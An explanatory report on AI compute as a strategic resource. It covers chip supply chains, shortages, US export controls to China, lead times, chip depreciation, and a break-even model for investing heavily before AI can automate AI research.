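# Compute Scarcity and National AI Capability: The Case for Heavy Investment Before a Decisive Threshold

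## What is compute, and why do governments treat it as a strategic resource?

Compute is the computing power that goes into developing and running artificial intelligence (AI). The word covers two quantities: the total number of calculations behind a single AI model, and the stock of chips that a company or country can use at a given time. Nearly all of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres, most of them in the United States. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned almost $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, the majority of it for AI, by the count in CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

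Some people defend spending on this scale even if revenue from today's customers never covers it. They expect the chips to be most valuable later, once AI systems can do AI research themselves, and they fear that a country short of chips at that point may not catch up.

### What the chips do

An AI chip does a great deal of arithmetic at once. A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, consists of a huge set of numbers learned from text. To produce the next fragment of a sentence, the chips multiply those numbers by others that represent the words so far, and add up the results. Each calculation is simple, but an ordinary processor would take far too long to do them all. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), developed from the chips that draw images on a screen, and the American company Nvidia dominates the market for them. Google designs a more specialised AI chip, the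 tensor processing unit (TPU).

One multiplication or one addition counts as one operation. Engineers rate a chip by how many operations it can do per second, written as FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second). Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so halving the precision roughly doubles the rate, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. But *Measuring Training Compute*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends counting every operation in a training run equally, whatever its precision.

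Nvidia's H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market, can do about 989 trillion operations a second on paper. Real runs fall well short of that, because chips wait for data and for one another. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed that the first stage of training reaches between 15 and 35 per cent of the peak. That is enough to work out what a run involves:

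chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

A run of 10²⁶ operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros, would take all eight billion people on Earth about 400 million years if each did one sum a second without rest. Chips running at a quarter of their peak speed would need about 112 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips working for 47 days. At $2 per chip-hour, which is within the range Denain and Wu used, the run would cost about $225 million.

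Making a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, takes a run of roughly that size. The European Union's AI Act sets a regulatory threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and an American rule that the US government has since withdrawn set one at 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ operations, and finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

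Companies usually keep their training compute totals secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of its Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. This suggests that the size of a training run is a rough guide to the resulting model's capability. His colleague Sam McCandlish concluded that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ misses strong models and that 10²⁵ would be better, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

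### Three uses for the same chips

A company can put its chips to three uses, and a chip busy with one is not available for the others.

The final training run, which produces the model that the company will release, has two main stages. The model first learns to predict text, which is called pretraining. It then practises tasks such as writing code or solving science problems, and training strengthens whatever worked, which is called reinforcement learning. Pretraining took 90 to 99 per cent of the total compute when European lawmakers drafted the AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Later stages have since become more important.

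Research compute is used for the work around that run: conducting experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, testing ideas that fail, and training models that nobody releases. It also includes the chips used to operate AI systems that do research.

Inference is running a finished model to do work, from answering one question to writing software for hours. An AI system doing research is technically running inference too, but that use counts as research because of its purpose.

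The final training run takes the least compute, though public discussion tends to dwell on it. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which final runs took 9.6 per cent. They found 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. The sample is only three companies, and the error bars are wide. The figures also measure dollars, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in operations performed is probably smaller. Still, final runs took less than a quarter of the spending at all three companies, even though their budgets differed more than tenfold.

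The share of compute used for inference varies by company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and half for research and training. If final training runs still took a tenth of the research and training half, they used about a twentieth of OpenAI's total compute. Anthropic devoted a larger share to research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. So nobody can infer a laboratory's research capacity from the size of its models.

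When chips run short, the three uses compete for them. A company has to limit customers' usage, raise prices, cut research or train a smaller model. CNAS cites Anthropic's tighter limits on Claude at peak hours as an example of limiting usage. The owner also benefits from being able to switch chips between uses. Many of the chips that serve paying customers today could move to research as soon as research becomes worth more, though the owner would lose the revenue they bring in.

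### The other inputs

Chips are useless without algorithms to run and data to process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described AI competition as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power, and criticised policymakers for neglecting the last. AI development also requires skilled researchers, electricity and money.

Algorithms are the hardest of these to control. Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods and data that give the same capability with less compute. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, cited research in which the compute needed for a given capability halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Analysts multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute, so a laboratory that doubles both its chips and its efficiency has four times as much effective compute.

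Human researchers have made most of these improvements, with growing help from the models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that AI systems "have begun to automate more" of the process of building themselves. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors, which then help build the next. Some people expect this to lead to a takeoff, a period of much faster progress that starts when AI systems do most AI research. Kaplan sees the prospect as a danger and wrote that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

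Training data can come from another company's model. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" and copies part of its ability using much less compute. The student usually stays weaker, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts.

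The leading AI companies that give a breakdown of their spending put more into compute than into talent and everything else combined. Chips and computing time account for 54 to 62 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's analysis. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Electricity use grows with compute. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts, as much as a microwave oven, and OpenAI's fleet grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million American homes.

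### From blueprint to data centre

A buyer can get chips only if somebody can make them, and very few companies can. Designing a chip takes a year or longer and produces a detailed blueprint, which the designer sends to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how the foundry makes the chips. A machine shines ultraviolet light through a kind of stencil onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, that has a light-sensitive coating. Chemicals then etch the pattern into the layer beneath. The foundry repeats this for many layers, over hundreds of steps, and a speck of dust can ruin the result. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines.

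Packaging then joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. This memory has become the most expensive part, making up about two thirds of an AI chip's component costs by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Finished chips go into servers, and the servers into data centres with their own cooling and power supply.

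| Step | Main companies | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD; Huawei | United States; China |
| EUV machines | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced chips | Taiwan, and newer plants abroad |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Data centres | Large cloud and AI companies | Mostly the United States, then China |
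| Electricity | Local generators and grids | Wherever the data centre stands |

No country controls the whole supply chain. The United States has the chip designers, and IFP, an American think tank, estimates that it also has roughly three quarters of the world's AI compute. But it depends on a Taiwanese manufacturer, which depends on a Dutch one. China is building a separate chain around Huawei. No one can expand the chain quickly, either. A new fabrication plant takes two to four years to build, so this year's supply of chips reflects what a few manufacturers decided some years ago. The delay between deciding to add compute and being able to use it is called the lead time.

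### How chips became a matter of state

IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* compares compute to oil and steel in the last century because all three are scarce, concentrated in few hands, open to control, and valuable to both economies and armies. The point about control matters most for policy. Compute is easier to control than ideas because data centres are physical and filled with machines from a handful of suppliers, though smugglers do get some chips into China.

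Not everyone accepts the comparison with oil. John Villasenor, writing for the Brookings Institution, argued that scarcity has pushed Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods. IAPS replies that if having fewer chips were an advantage, companies would be selling theirs, but companies and countries are scrambling for more. That refutes the idea that shortage helps, but it doesn't show that the biggest owner wins, since the buyers could all be overpaying. Unlike oil in the ground, chips also become outdated, so the timing of purchases matters. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

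The United States began restricting sales of chip-making equipment to China in 2019, but the turning point came in October 2022, when it first placed broad controls on advanced AI chips. It tightened them in 2023 and again in 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration introduced a framework that capped chip exports to most countries. The Trump administration rescinded that framework and began using chips as an inducement. In May 2025 it announced a partnership with the United Arab Emirates that included a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and another with Saudi Arabia that came with more than $80 billion of investments. China, meanwhile, was putting close to $100 billion into its own chip industry through a state fund, according to Egan. By 2026 the United States was promoting exports of American AI systems to friendly countries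 and working with allies on chip supply through an initiative called Pax Silica. It also had a national programme to give its own researchers access to compute, for which Congress approved $30 million, about one dollar for every $23,000 that the largest private companies were investing.

Governments that act this way assume that chips in place today will still matter in a few years. The case for early investment rests on the stronger claim that heavy spending now is worth its cost because the capacity will prove decisive after a later threshold, a level of AI capability beyond which the leader gains a large and lasting advantage. In most versions, that threshold is AI that can do AI research. If the claim is right, a country that waits for the threshold before it builds will be waiting for factories while its rivals pull ahead. But the claim could be wrong, either because good algorithms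 spread faster than chips or because no single threshold is decisive. In that case, a great deal of money will have gone into machines that stay at the frontier for about four years.

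## Why spend heavily before the threshold instead of waiting for it?

The case for early investment has five premises, and different evidence bears on each.

1. A threshold is coming, and soon enough that capacity built in the next few years will still be useful. Forecasts bear on this, as do measurements of how much research AI systems already do.
2. Compute will be worth far more after the threshold, because chips will then run the researchers as well as their experiments. That depends on whether AI research runs short of chips or of ideas.
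3. Nobody can buy a lot of capacity quickly. Delivery times and construction records test this fairly directly.
4. A country that starts late cannot catch up. The main evidence against this is that Chinese developers have stayed close with far fewer chips.
5. The cost of being ready is bearable for as long as the wait lasts. That depends on revenue, on borrowing and on how fast chips age.

The full argument needs all five premises. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give about a 33 per cent chance to all five being true. Heavy early spending could still be justified, since a one-in-three chance of avoiding an enormous loss can be worth a lot of money. Such spending is a kind of insurance, and people who agree about the danger can still disagree about how much to pay for it.

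### Who makes the case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the argument its best-known form in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence, to take over AI research. Hundreds of millions of copies could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, according to a summary by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). The result would be superintelligence, AI vastly more capable than people.

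*Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, chapter IIIa of *Situational Awareness*, extends the trend in the largest training clusters from about $500 million in 2022 to more than $1 trillion around 2030, when a single cluster would need 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production. It also gives a rough guess of $500 billion for worldwide AI investment in 2026. That was a good guess, judging by what the largest American technology companies planned to spend that year.

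Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough to reach AGI. The trillion-dollar cluster might be for running the systems that came afterwards, when having the most compute would "probably still really matter". He expected revenue to justify each round of investment, and saw national security as a reason for governments to step in if it did not.

*Situational Awareness* is much more emphatic that the disadvantage of a late start could be permanent. It compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition that barely matched the Iraqi army in numbers destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. If progress is fast enough, it says, a lead of a few months might be decisive. It also argues that a long lead would help with safety, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead,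 could pause for six months to make sure it could control its systems.

Parts of the essay are hard to reconcile with a plan to win by buying chips. Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. He thought America's lead in algorithms might be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger within a few years, if the laboratories kept China from stealing them. He also expected China to be very good at construction, since in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. If electricity limits the largest clusters, as he believed, America could lose a race to build them.

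Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, gives a more recent version of the argument by describing two ways 2028 could look. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls and disrupted distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the lead is growing, and abilities that American laboratories release in 2028 reach China only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, the United States has left the gaps open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad.

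Anthropic's reasoning about compute is close to the second and fourth premises. More chips allow more experiments, experiments lead to better algorithms, and the cycle speeds up as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic argues that an advantage in compute therefore "compounds into algorithmic advantage" and then into a durable lead. It thinks people will probably look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI", because American companies have the best models, the most chips and the most money. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's total output of processing power is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

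To show why a lead matters, Anthropic points to its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws without human help. Anthropic gave selected partners access in April 2026, and the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs that month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A head start of months is enough to gain this advantage. But defenders can also use that time to fix the flaws, so the example does not show that a lead in one year determines who is ahead the next.

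The lead of 12 to 24 months is a conditional forecast. Anthropic put the actual lead in May 2026 at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. It says the lead was this short, despite a very large American advantage in chips, because Chinese laboratories smuggle chips, rent them abroad and copy American models. It argues that the gap would widen if the United States stopped these practices. If Chinese developers have stayed close mainly through their own ingenuity, stopping them will widen the gap much less.

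Anthropic also expects a continuing contest with no finish line, over model quality, adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability. It accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could win by using them better. This position is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's and makes early spending less urgent, because a latecomer loses less and has more chances to recover when there is no decisive moment. But the company also writes of a chance to "lock in" its lead, which is hard to reconcile with a contest that never ends.

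Anthropic would gain commercially from what it recommends. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors, action against distillation would protect its models from copying, and a campaign to export American AI would widen its market. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. The recommendations are also far more about keeping chips from China than about buying more of them, so someone could accept everything in the paper and still think American companies are spending too much.

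Mark Zuckerberg made this argument for a single company during Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), telling investors that Meta should "aggressively front-load building capacity" in case superintelligence came early. If it came late, Meta could use the chips to improve its advertising and recommendations, or rent them out. At worst, Meta would have built a couple of years too soon and would take "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity. Meta can take this risk because its large, profitable business can use more compute anyway. A laboratory that sells only AI is less able to absorb the loss or find another use for the chips.

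### How long it takes to add compute

Small buyers don't need to plan ahead, because a company that wants a few hundred chips can rent them within days. The wait is longer when a buyer wants more chips than existing data centres can hold, and longer still when several buyers together want more than existing factories can make. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time at each scale.

| What the buyer has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
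|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | About $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build an advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for every tenfold increase in investment. The investment column shows the buyer's total spending on compute when each obstacle starts to matter. The $300 billion in the last row is therefore total spending, not the cost of one factory, and Aschenbrenner put a large factory at about $20 billion. The four to five years in that row include permits and other work before construction.

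Some builders are much faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, whereas Epoch AI would have expected a project of that size to take up to two years. Enough money and determination can evidently speed up the construction of one site, but xAI was buying chips that existing factories could supply. A country that tried to multiply its whole stock of compute would have to wait for new factories, however fast its builders worked.

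Electricity can take longer still. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach's review of the essay's forecasts, reports that manufacturers of the largest gas turbines were quoting lead times of up to six years. In the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, the student Benson Pham writes that data centres in some places wait up to seven years for a grid connection. The technology news site The Information found that power for the most ambitious sites was arriving much more slowly than their owners had announced.

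So the third premise holds up well for large amounts of compute, but it also creates a problem for the argument. If the threshold arrives in 2028, a chip factory started in December 2026 won't be finished in time, and neither will many of the power plants. Only capacity already under way, plus whatever builders can rush, will be ready. A country that starts now is mostly preparing for a threshold around 2029 or later.

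Epoch AI instead concludes from the same figures that longer lead times will slow the expansion of compute. Investors don't know what the returns will be, so they prefer to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the results before going on. Longer lead times make them wait longer for each set of results. On past trends OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push this to about 2035. The economic model GATE implies that the world should invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, but Epoch AI calls that prediction dubious because a model that calculates the optimal investment leaves out how much an investor loses by guessing wrong.

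### What ages and what lasts

When a chip sits idle for an hour, that hour of compute is lost. The chip still works afterward, but newer chips meanwhile offer more compute for the same money.

If performance per dollar improves 1.4 times a year, money spent three years before the threshold buys about 36 per cent as much compute as it would at the threshold (1 ÷ 1.4³). The recent rate is higher. Epoch AI calculated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. At that rate, money buys about two thirds as much if spent one year early and about 30 per cent as much if spent three years early. The estimate's uncertainty range is 36 to 66 per cent a year, which puts the three-year figure between about 40 and 22 per cent.

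These gains come in jumps. Performance per dollar barely improved from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A buyer who waits for a new generation of chips can therefore get much more performance for the same money than one who buys just before it.

The comparison still understates the value of buying early. Early buyers use their chips during the three years to serve customers, train models and run experiments, and they keep what they learn from the experiments. The comparison also assumes that chips will go on getting cheaper after the threshold. If AI systems suddenly become able to do most research, every laboratory and many governments will want more chips at the same time, and prices may rise, which could eliminate the savings from waiting.

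Whether old chips would still be worth running by then is disputed. They rarely break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) found that cloud companies had kept several generations in service for seven to nine years, and that one American research centre had physically replaced fewer than 1 per cent of its chips a year. Large technology companies typically assume in their accounts that chips last six years, while sceptics say three. Michael Burry, an investor who famously bet against American mortgages before 2008, estimates that the largest companies will understate the cost of ageing chips by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) sets out the dispute and rightly points out that a chip which still works may never have earned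 back its price.

For a country preparing for a threshold, the other possible uses of a chip's electricity matter more than the chip's accounting life. A chip too old to train frontier models can still run finished ones, including models that do research. Owners will keep every old chip running if chips are the scarce input after the threshold, but if electricity is scarce, they will replace old chips with ones that do more computation per watt.

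The parts of a data centre that take longest to obtain also last longest. Sequoia Capital's *Steel, Servers and Power* describes developers leasing data centres to technology companies for 15 or 20 years, long enough for several generations of chips. A power connection even gains value as chips become more efficient. If leading AI chips keep improving at the rate reported in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, a one-gigawatt site can host about 2.7 times as much compute after three years, once the owner replaces the chips. Factories and the skills of the people who build and run them also last.

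Most of the money nevertheless goes on equipment that loses value quickly. In a projection by the consultancy McKinsey, which The Information reported, chips and other computing equipment cost $4.4 trillion, construction and land about $1 trillion, and electrical gear, machinery and fibre networks nearly another $1 trillion. Computing equipment therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the spending on these items.

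It may therefore be cheaper to secure the land, power and buildings early and buy the chips late. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, described a similar approach on the same call as Zuckerberg, saying the company was preparing sites so that it could add capacity quickly when needed. A whole country can do this only up to a point, because chip manufacturers expand their factories when they have orders and won't keep an expensive plant half idle in case a government wants it in 2030. Somebody has to buy chips every year to keep the factories growing, even though each year's chips will soon be out of date.

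### How likely does the threshold have to be?

A simple rule shows how the premises fit together. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a country decides once a year whether to go on spending heavily. If it does, it pays a cost c and gets back revenue r. If it stops, it saves the difference, but it runs a risk h that the threshold comes that year and catches it unprepared, at a loss of V. It should keep spending for another year while

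h × V > c − r

Suppose a year's spending is $700 billion, close to what the five largest American spenders planned for 2026, and revenue is $300 billion, leaving a net cost of $400 billion. If being late would lose $5 trillion, about a sixth of a year's American economic output, the break-even chance of reaching the threshold is 400 ÷ 5,000, or 8 per cent a year. Continued spending makes sense only for those who think the threshold is likelier than that.

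| Loss from being late (V) | Revenue of $100bn | Revenue of $300bn | Revenue of $500bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| $5 trillion | 12% | 8% | 4% |
| $20 trillion | 3% | 2% | 1% |

The answer depends heavily on V, which nobody can measure. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner that latecomers may never recover will put V at tens of trillions of dollars or more, and then even a 1 or 2 per cent chance justifies the spending. This is also a weakness of the argument, because a large enough V would justify almost any budget. Revenue is easier to observe than V. When V is $5 trillion, each extra $100 billion of revenue lowers the break-even chance by two percentage points, and if revenue covers the whole cost, the spending makes sense even without a threshold.

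The wait can also be long. If the threshold has exactly an 8 per cent chance of arriving each year, there is about a 66 per cent chance that it will not have come after five years, by which time the country will have spent a net $2 trillion. It would then be hard to tell whether the policy was a mistake. The threshold's absence would not prove that it was, just as five years without a fire do not prove that a homeowner should have skipped insurance.

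The rule assumes that a latecomer can never catch up. If a latecomer could recover 60 per cent of the loss within a few years, V would fall from $5 trillion to $2 trillion, and the break-even chance would rise to 20 per cent. The rule also ignores lead times. Money spent in 2026 buys protection for 2027 or 2028, so the relevant h is the chance of a threshold in those years. Finally, it leaves out the durability of chips, which strengthens the case for spending. If one year's spending gave full protection for two years, the break-even chance would fall by about half, to roughly 4 per cent.

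If China responds to American spending by building more compute of its own, both countries pay and neither pulls ahead. The United States may still have to spend, since stopping alone would be worse, but only to avoid falling behind. Spending could also bring the threshold forward, before anyone knows how to control the systems that cross it. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both answer that a comfortable lead gives the leader time to be careful. That helps only if the leader uses the time that way, and a government that has spent trillions of dollars to get ahead may be reluctant to slow down.

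The rule compares spending everything with spending nothing, but real decisions are also about how much to spend. Amodei and Dwarkesh Patel argued about this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute, since Amodei thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be only a year or two away. Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring substantially more than buying $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei allowed that there would be "some gain", but weighed it against the chance that the competitor would go bankrupt first.

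Amodei had worked through the numbers for Anthropic, which began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year after growing tenfold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic would have to order the compute well in advance. If it committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and revenue came to only $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. The same would happen if the AI geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of 2027. So although Anthropic's paper treats compute as the key to a lasting lead, Amodei would not risk the company on a particular date. He bought enough compute to do well if growth was strong, but not enough for the fastest growth he could imagine.

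Aschenbrenner ran into this problem as an investor. He had started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, to invest based on his forecasts, and it had $1.5 billion by October 2025. In July 2026, after AI stocks fell, banks that had lent to the fund put pressure on it, and it sold its listed shares to the much larger firm Citadel, according to the news site Semafor. The fund had lost most of its value, though by August it had returned with a $400 million bet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value*). This doesn't show that he was wrong about AI, because an investor who borrows can be right about what will happen and still lose money by being wrong about when.

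A country can wait longer than a fund or a company, and it would suffer losses that no company counts, such as military weakness. Pham's essay therefore argues that the government should take on infrastructure risks that private lenders won't carry for long enough, and promise to buy some of the output. If V falls mostly on the nation, private companies will spend too little by the nation's standards. But public backing would remove some of the fear of bankruptcy that made Amodei cautious, and taxpayers would pay if the threshold came late.

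## How scarce are AI chips, and how are they divided between countries?

Companies building AI data centres were most often short of electricity in 2024 and 2025, but in 2026 they were short of chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was again chips. A few weeks earlier, C. C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, had told investors that customers wanted the company to fix the silicon shortage and ignore everything else. CNAS collected more than a dozen such statements in its May 2026 report and concluded that chip production would limit the growth of compute for at least another year. In November, Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* of the chip market still found that demand exceeded supply.

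People who buy and sell chips have reasons to talk up demand, so prices are better evidence of scarcity than what they say. Rents for older chips normally fall as better ones arrive, but Nvidia's H100, a 2023 chip, cost more to rent in 2026 than it had several years earlier. The typical rent for its successor, the H200, rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later.

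The shortage has developed because demand has grown even faster than supply. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. As an example of the growth in demand, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026.

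### Why the factories fell behind

Chip manufacturers were slow to believe in the AI boom. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022. During the pandemic, customers who feared a shortage had ordered the same chips twice, and manufacturers lost money on the surplus after expanding to meet orders that overstated real demand. Repeated cycles like this have reduced the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC's CEO, C.C. Wei, admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real.

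An AI chip needs three things that are hard to make quickly, and a shortage of any one delays the chip.

TSMC cuts the part of an AI chip that does the arithmetic from logic wafers. Late in 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for the company's advanced processes was about three times what it could produce. TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, which make today's best AI chips, went from about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025 to around 100 per cent by the end of the year, and the company postponed maintenance to produce more. Until then AI companies had been able to get extra wafers by outbidding smartphone makers, but that only works while smartphone makers still have wafers to give up. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis expects AI to take about 60 per cent of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

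High-bandwidth memory is scarce for a similar reason. It is made in the same factories as the ordinary memory in phones and laptops, but a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers, and each generation of AI chips needs more gigabytes. AI now accounts for most of the demand for this family of memory. Some memory prices rose more than 600 per cent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the personal computer market by 11 per cent and the smartphone market by 13 per cent in 2026. The American manufacturer Micron said it could supply only half to two thirds of what its customers wanted.

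Packaging was the tightest limit on AI chip production in 2023. TSMC has expanded its packaging capacity a good deal since then, but not enough to meet demand. Analysts cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million, reportedly because Google couldn't get enough packaging.

New factories take years to build, so the shortage will ease slowly. Wei expected supply to meet demand in 2027, while the head of the Korean memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Customers have already booked TSMC's newest process through 2028, along with the whole output of an Arizona factory on which construction had not begun. Electricity may also become the main limit again. For some companies it still was in late 2025, when Microsoft named energy as its chief worry. A company that expects to be short of power orders fewer chips, which gives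 manufacturers less reason to expand and can lead to another chip shortage.

This complicates the case for early investment. If American companies had decided in January 2026 to spend another $100 billion on chips that year, factories could not have made many more. Much of the money would have gone to higher prices or to outbidding other buyers. In the short run, extra spending affects who gets the chips more than how many are made. It increases the total only later, by persuading manufacturers to add capacity.

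### When a chip for China is a chip lost to America

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to China. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP) in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026), making new chips for China leaves fewer for American customers if both sets of chips need the same inputs, at least one of those inputs is scarce, and American customers would otherwise have got the scarce input. IFP judged that all three conditions were very probably met in 2026.

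The H200 and the newer B200, for example, use the same kind of memory stack. If the supply of those stacks is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s. A B200 does more than twice as much processing as an H200, so America loses about 1.7 times as much computing power as China gains. Nvidia appears to face this trade-off. When sales to China stalled in March 2026, it moved manufacturing capacity from the H200 to its next generation of chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered.

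That reasoning doesn't apply to chips that already exist. Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. Its combined quarterly sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from a peak of 791,000 to 23,000 because buyers wanted newer models. Sending old stock to China uses no factory time. The United States would still lose chips if an American company would have bought them at the Chinese price of about $27,000 each, but outsiders can't check this because large buyers negotiate in private. IFP called the public evidence of any such loss weak.

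A chip that leaves the United States can remain under American control. Most exports to friendly countries go to data centres that American companies are building there, and those companies decide how the chips are used. CNAS argues that if these companies had to keep every chip at home, they might not have enough buildings with power to run them all. It therefore wants to block sales to China and encourage sales to allies, which is consistent if the aim is American control of compute, including compute abroad.

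Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has to use Chinese factories, so its production takes no TSMC capacity from American customers. It competes with them only when it obtains foreign memory. The claim that every chip sold to China is one fewer for America describes new production in 2026 well, but over a decade Chinese orders would help pay for more factories, so the total supply would not stay fixed.

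### How large is the American lead?

Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan published estimates in December 2026 of the compute available to the largest AI developers. They measure it in B300 equivalents, the number of Nvidia B300 chips with the same processing rate. The five largest American developers have an average of 1.37 million B300 equivalents, and the five largest Chinese developers have an average of 130,000. The American average is about 10 times the Chinese average, with an 80 per cent interval of 6 to 18 times.

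Individual laboratories differ widely from these averages, especially in China. OpenAI and Anthropic have about 1.8 million each. Seed, the AI research division of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, has about 350,000, more than half of the total for the five Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese laboratory abroad, has about 35,000. OpenAI therefore has about five times as much compute as its best-equipped Chinese competitor and about fifty times as much as DeepSeek.

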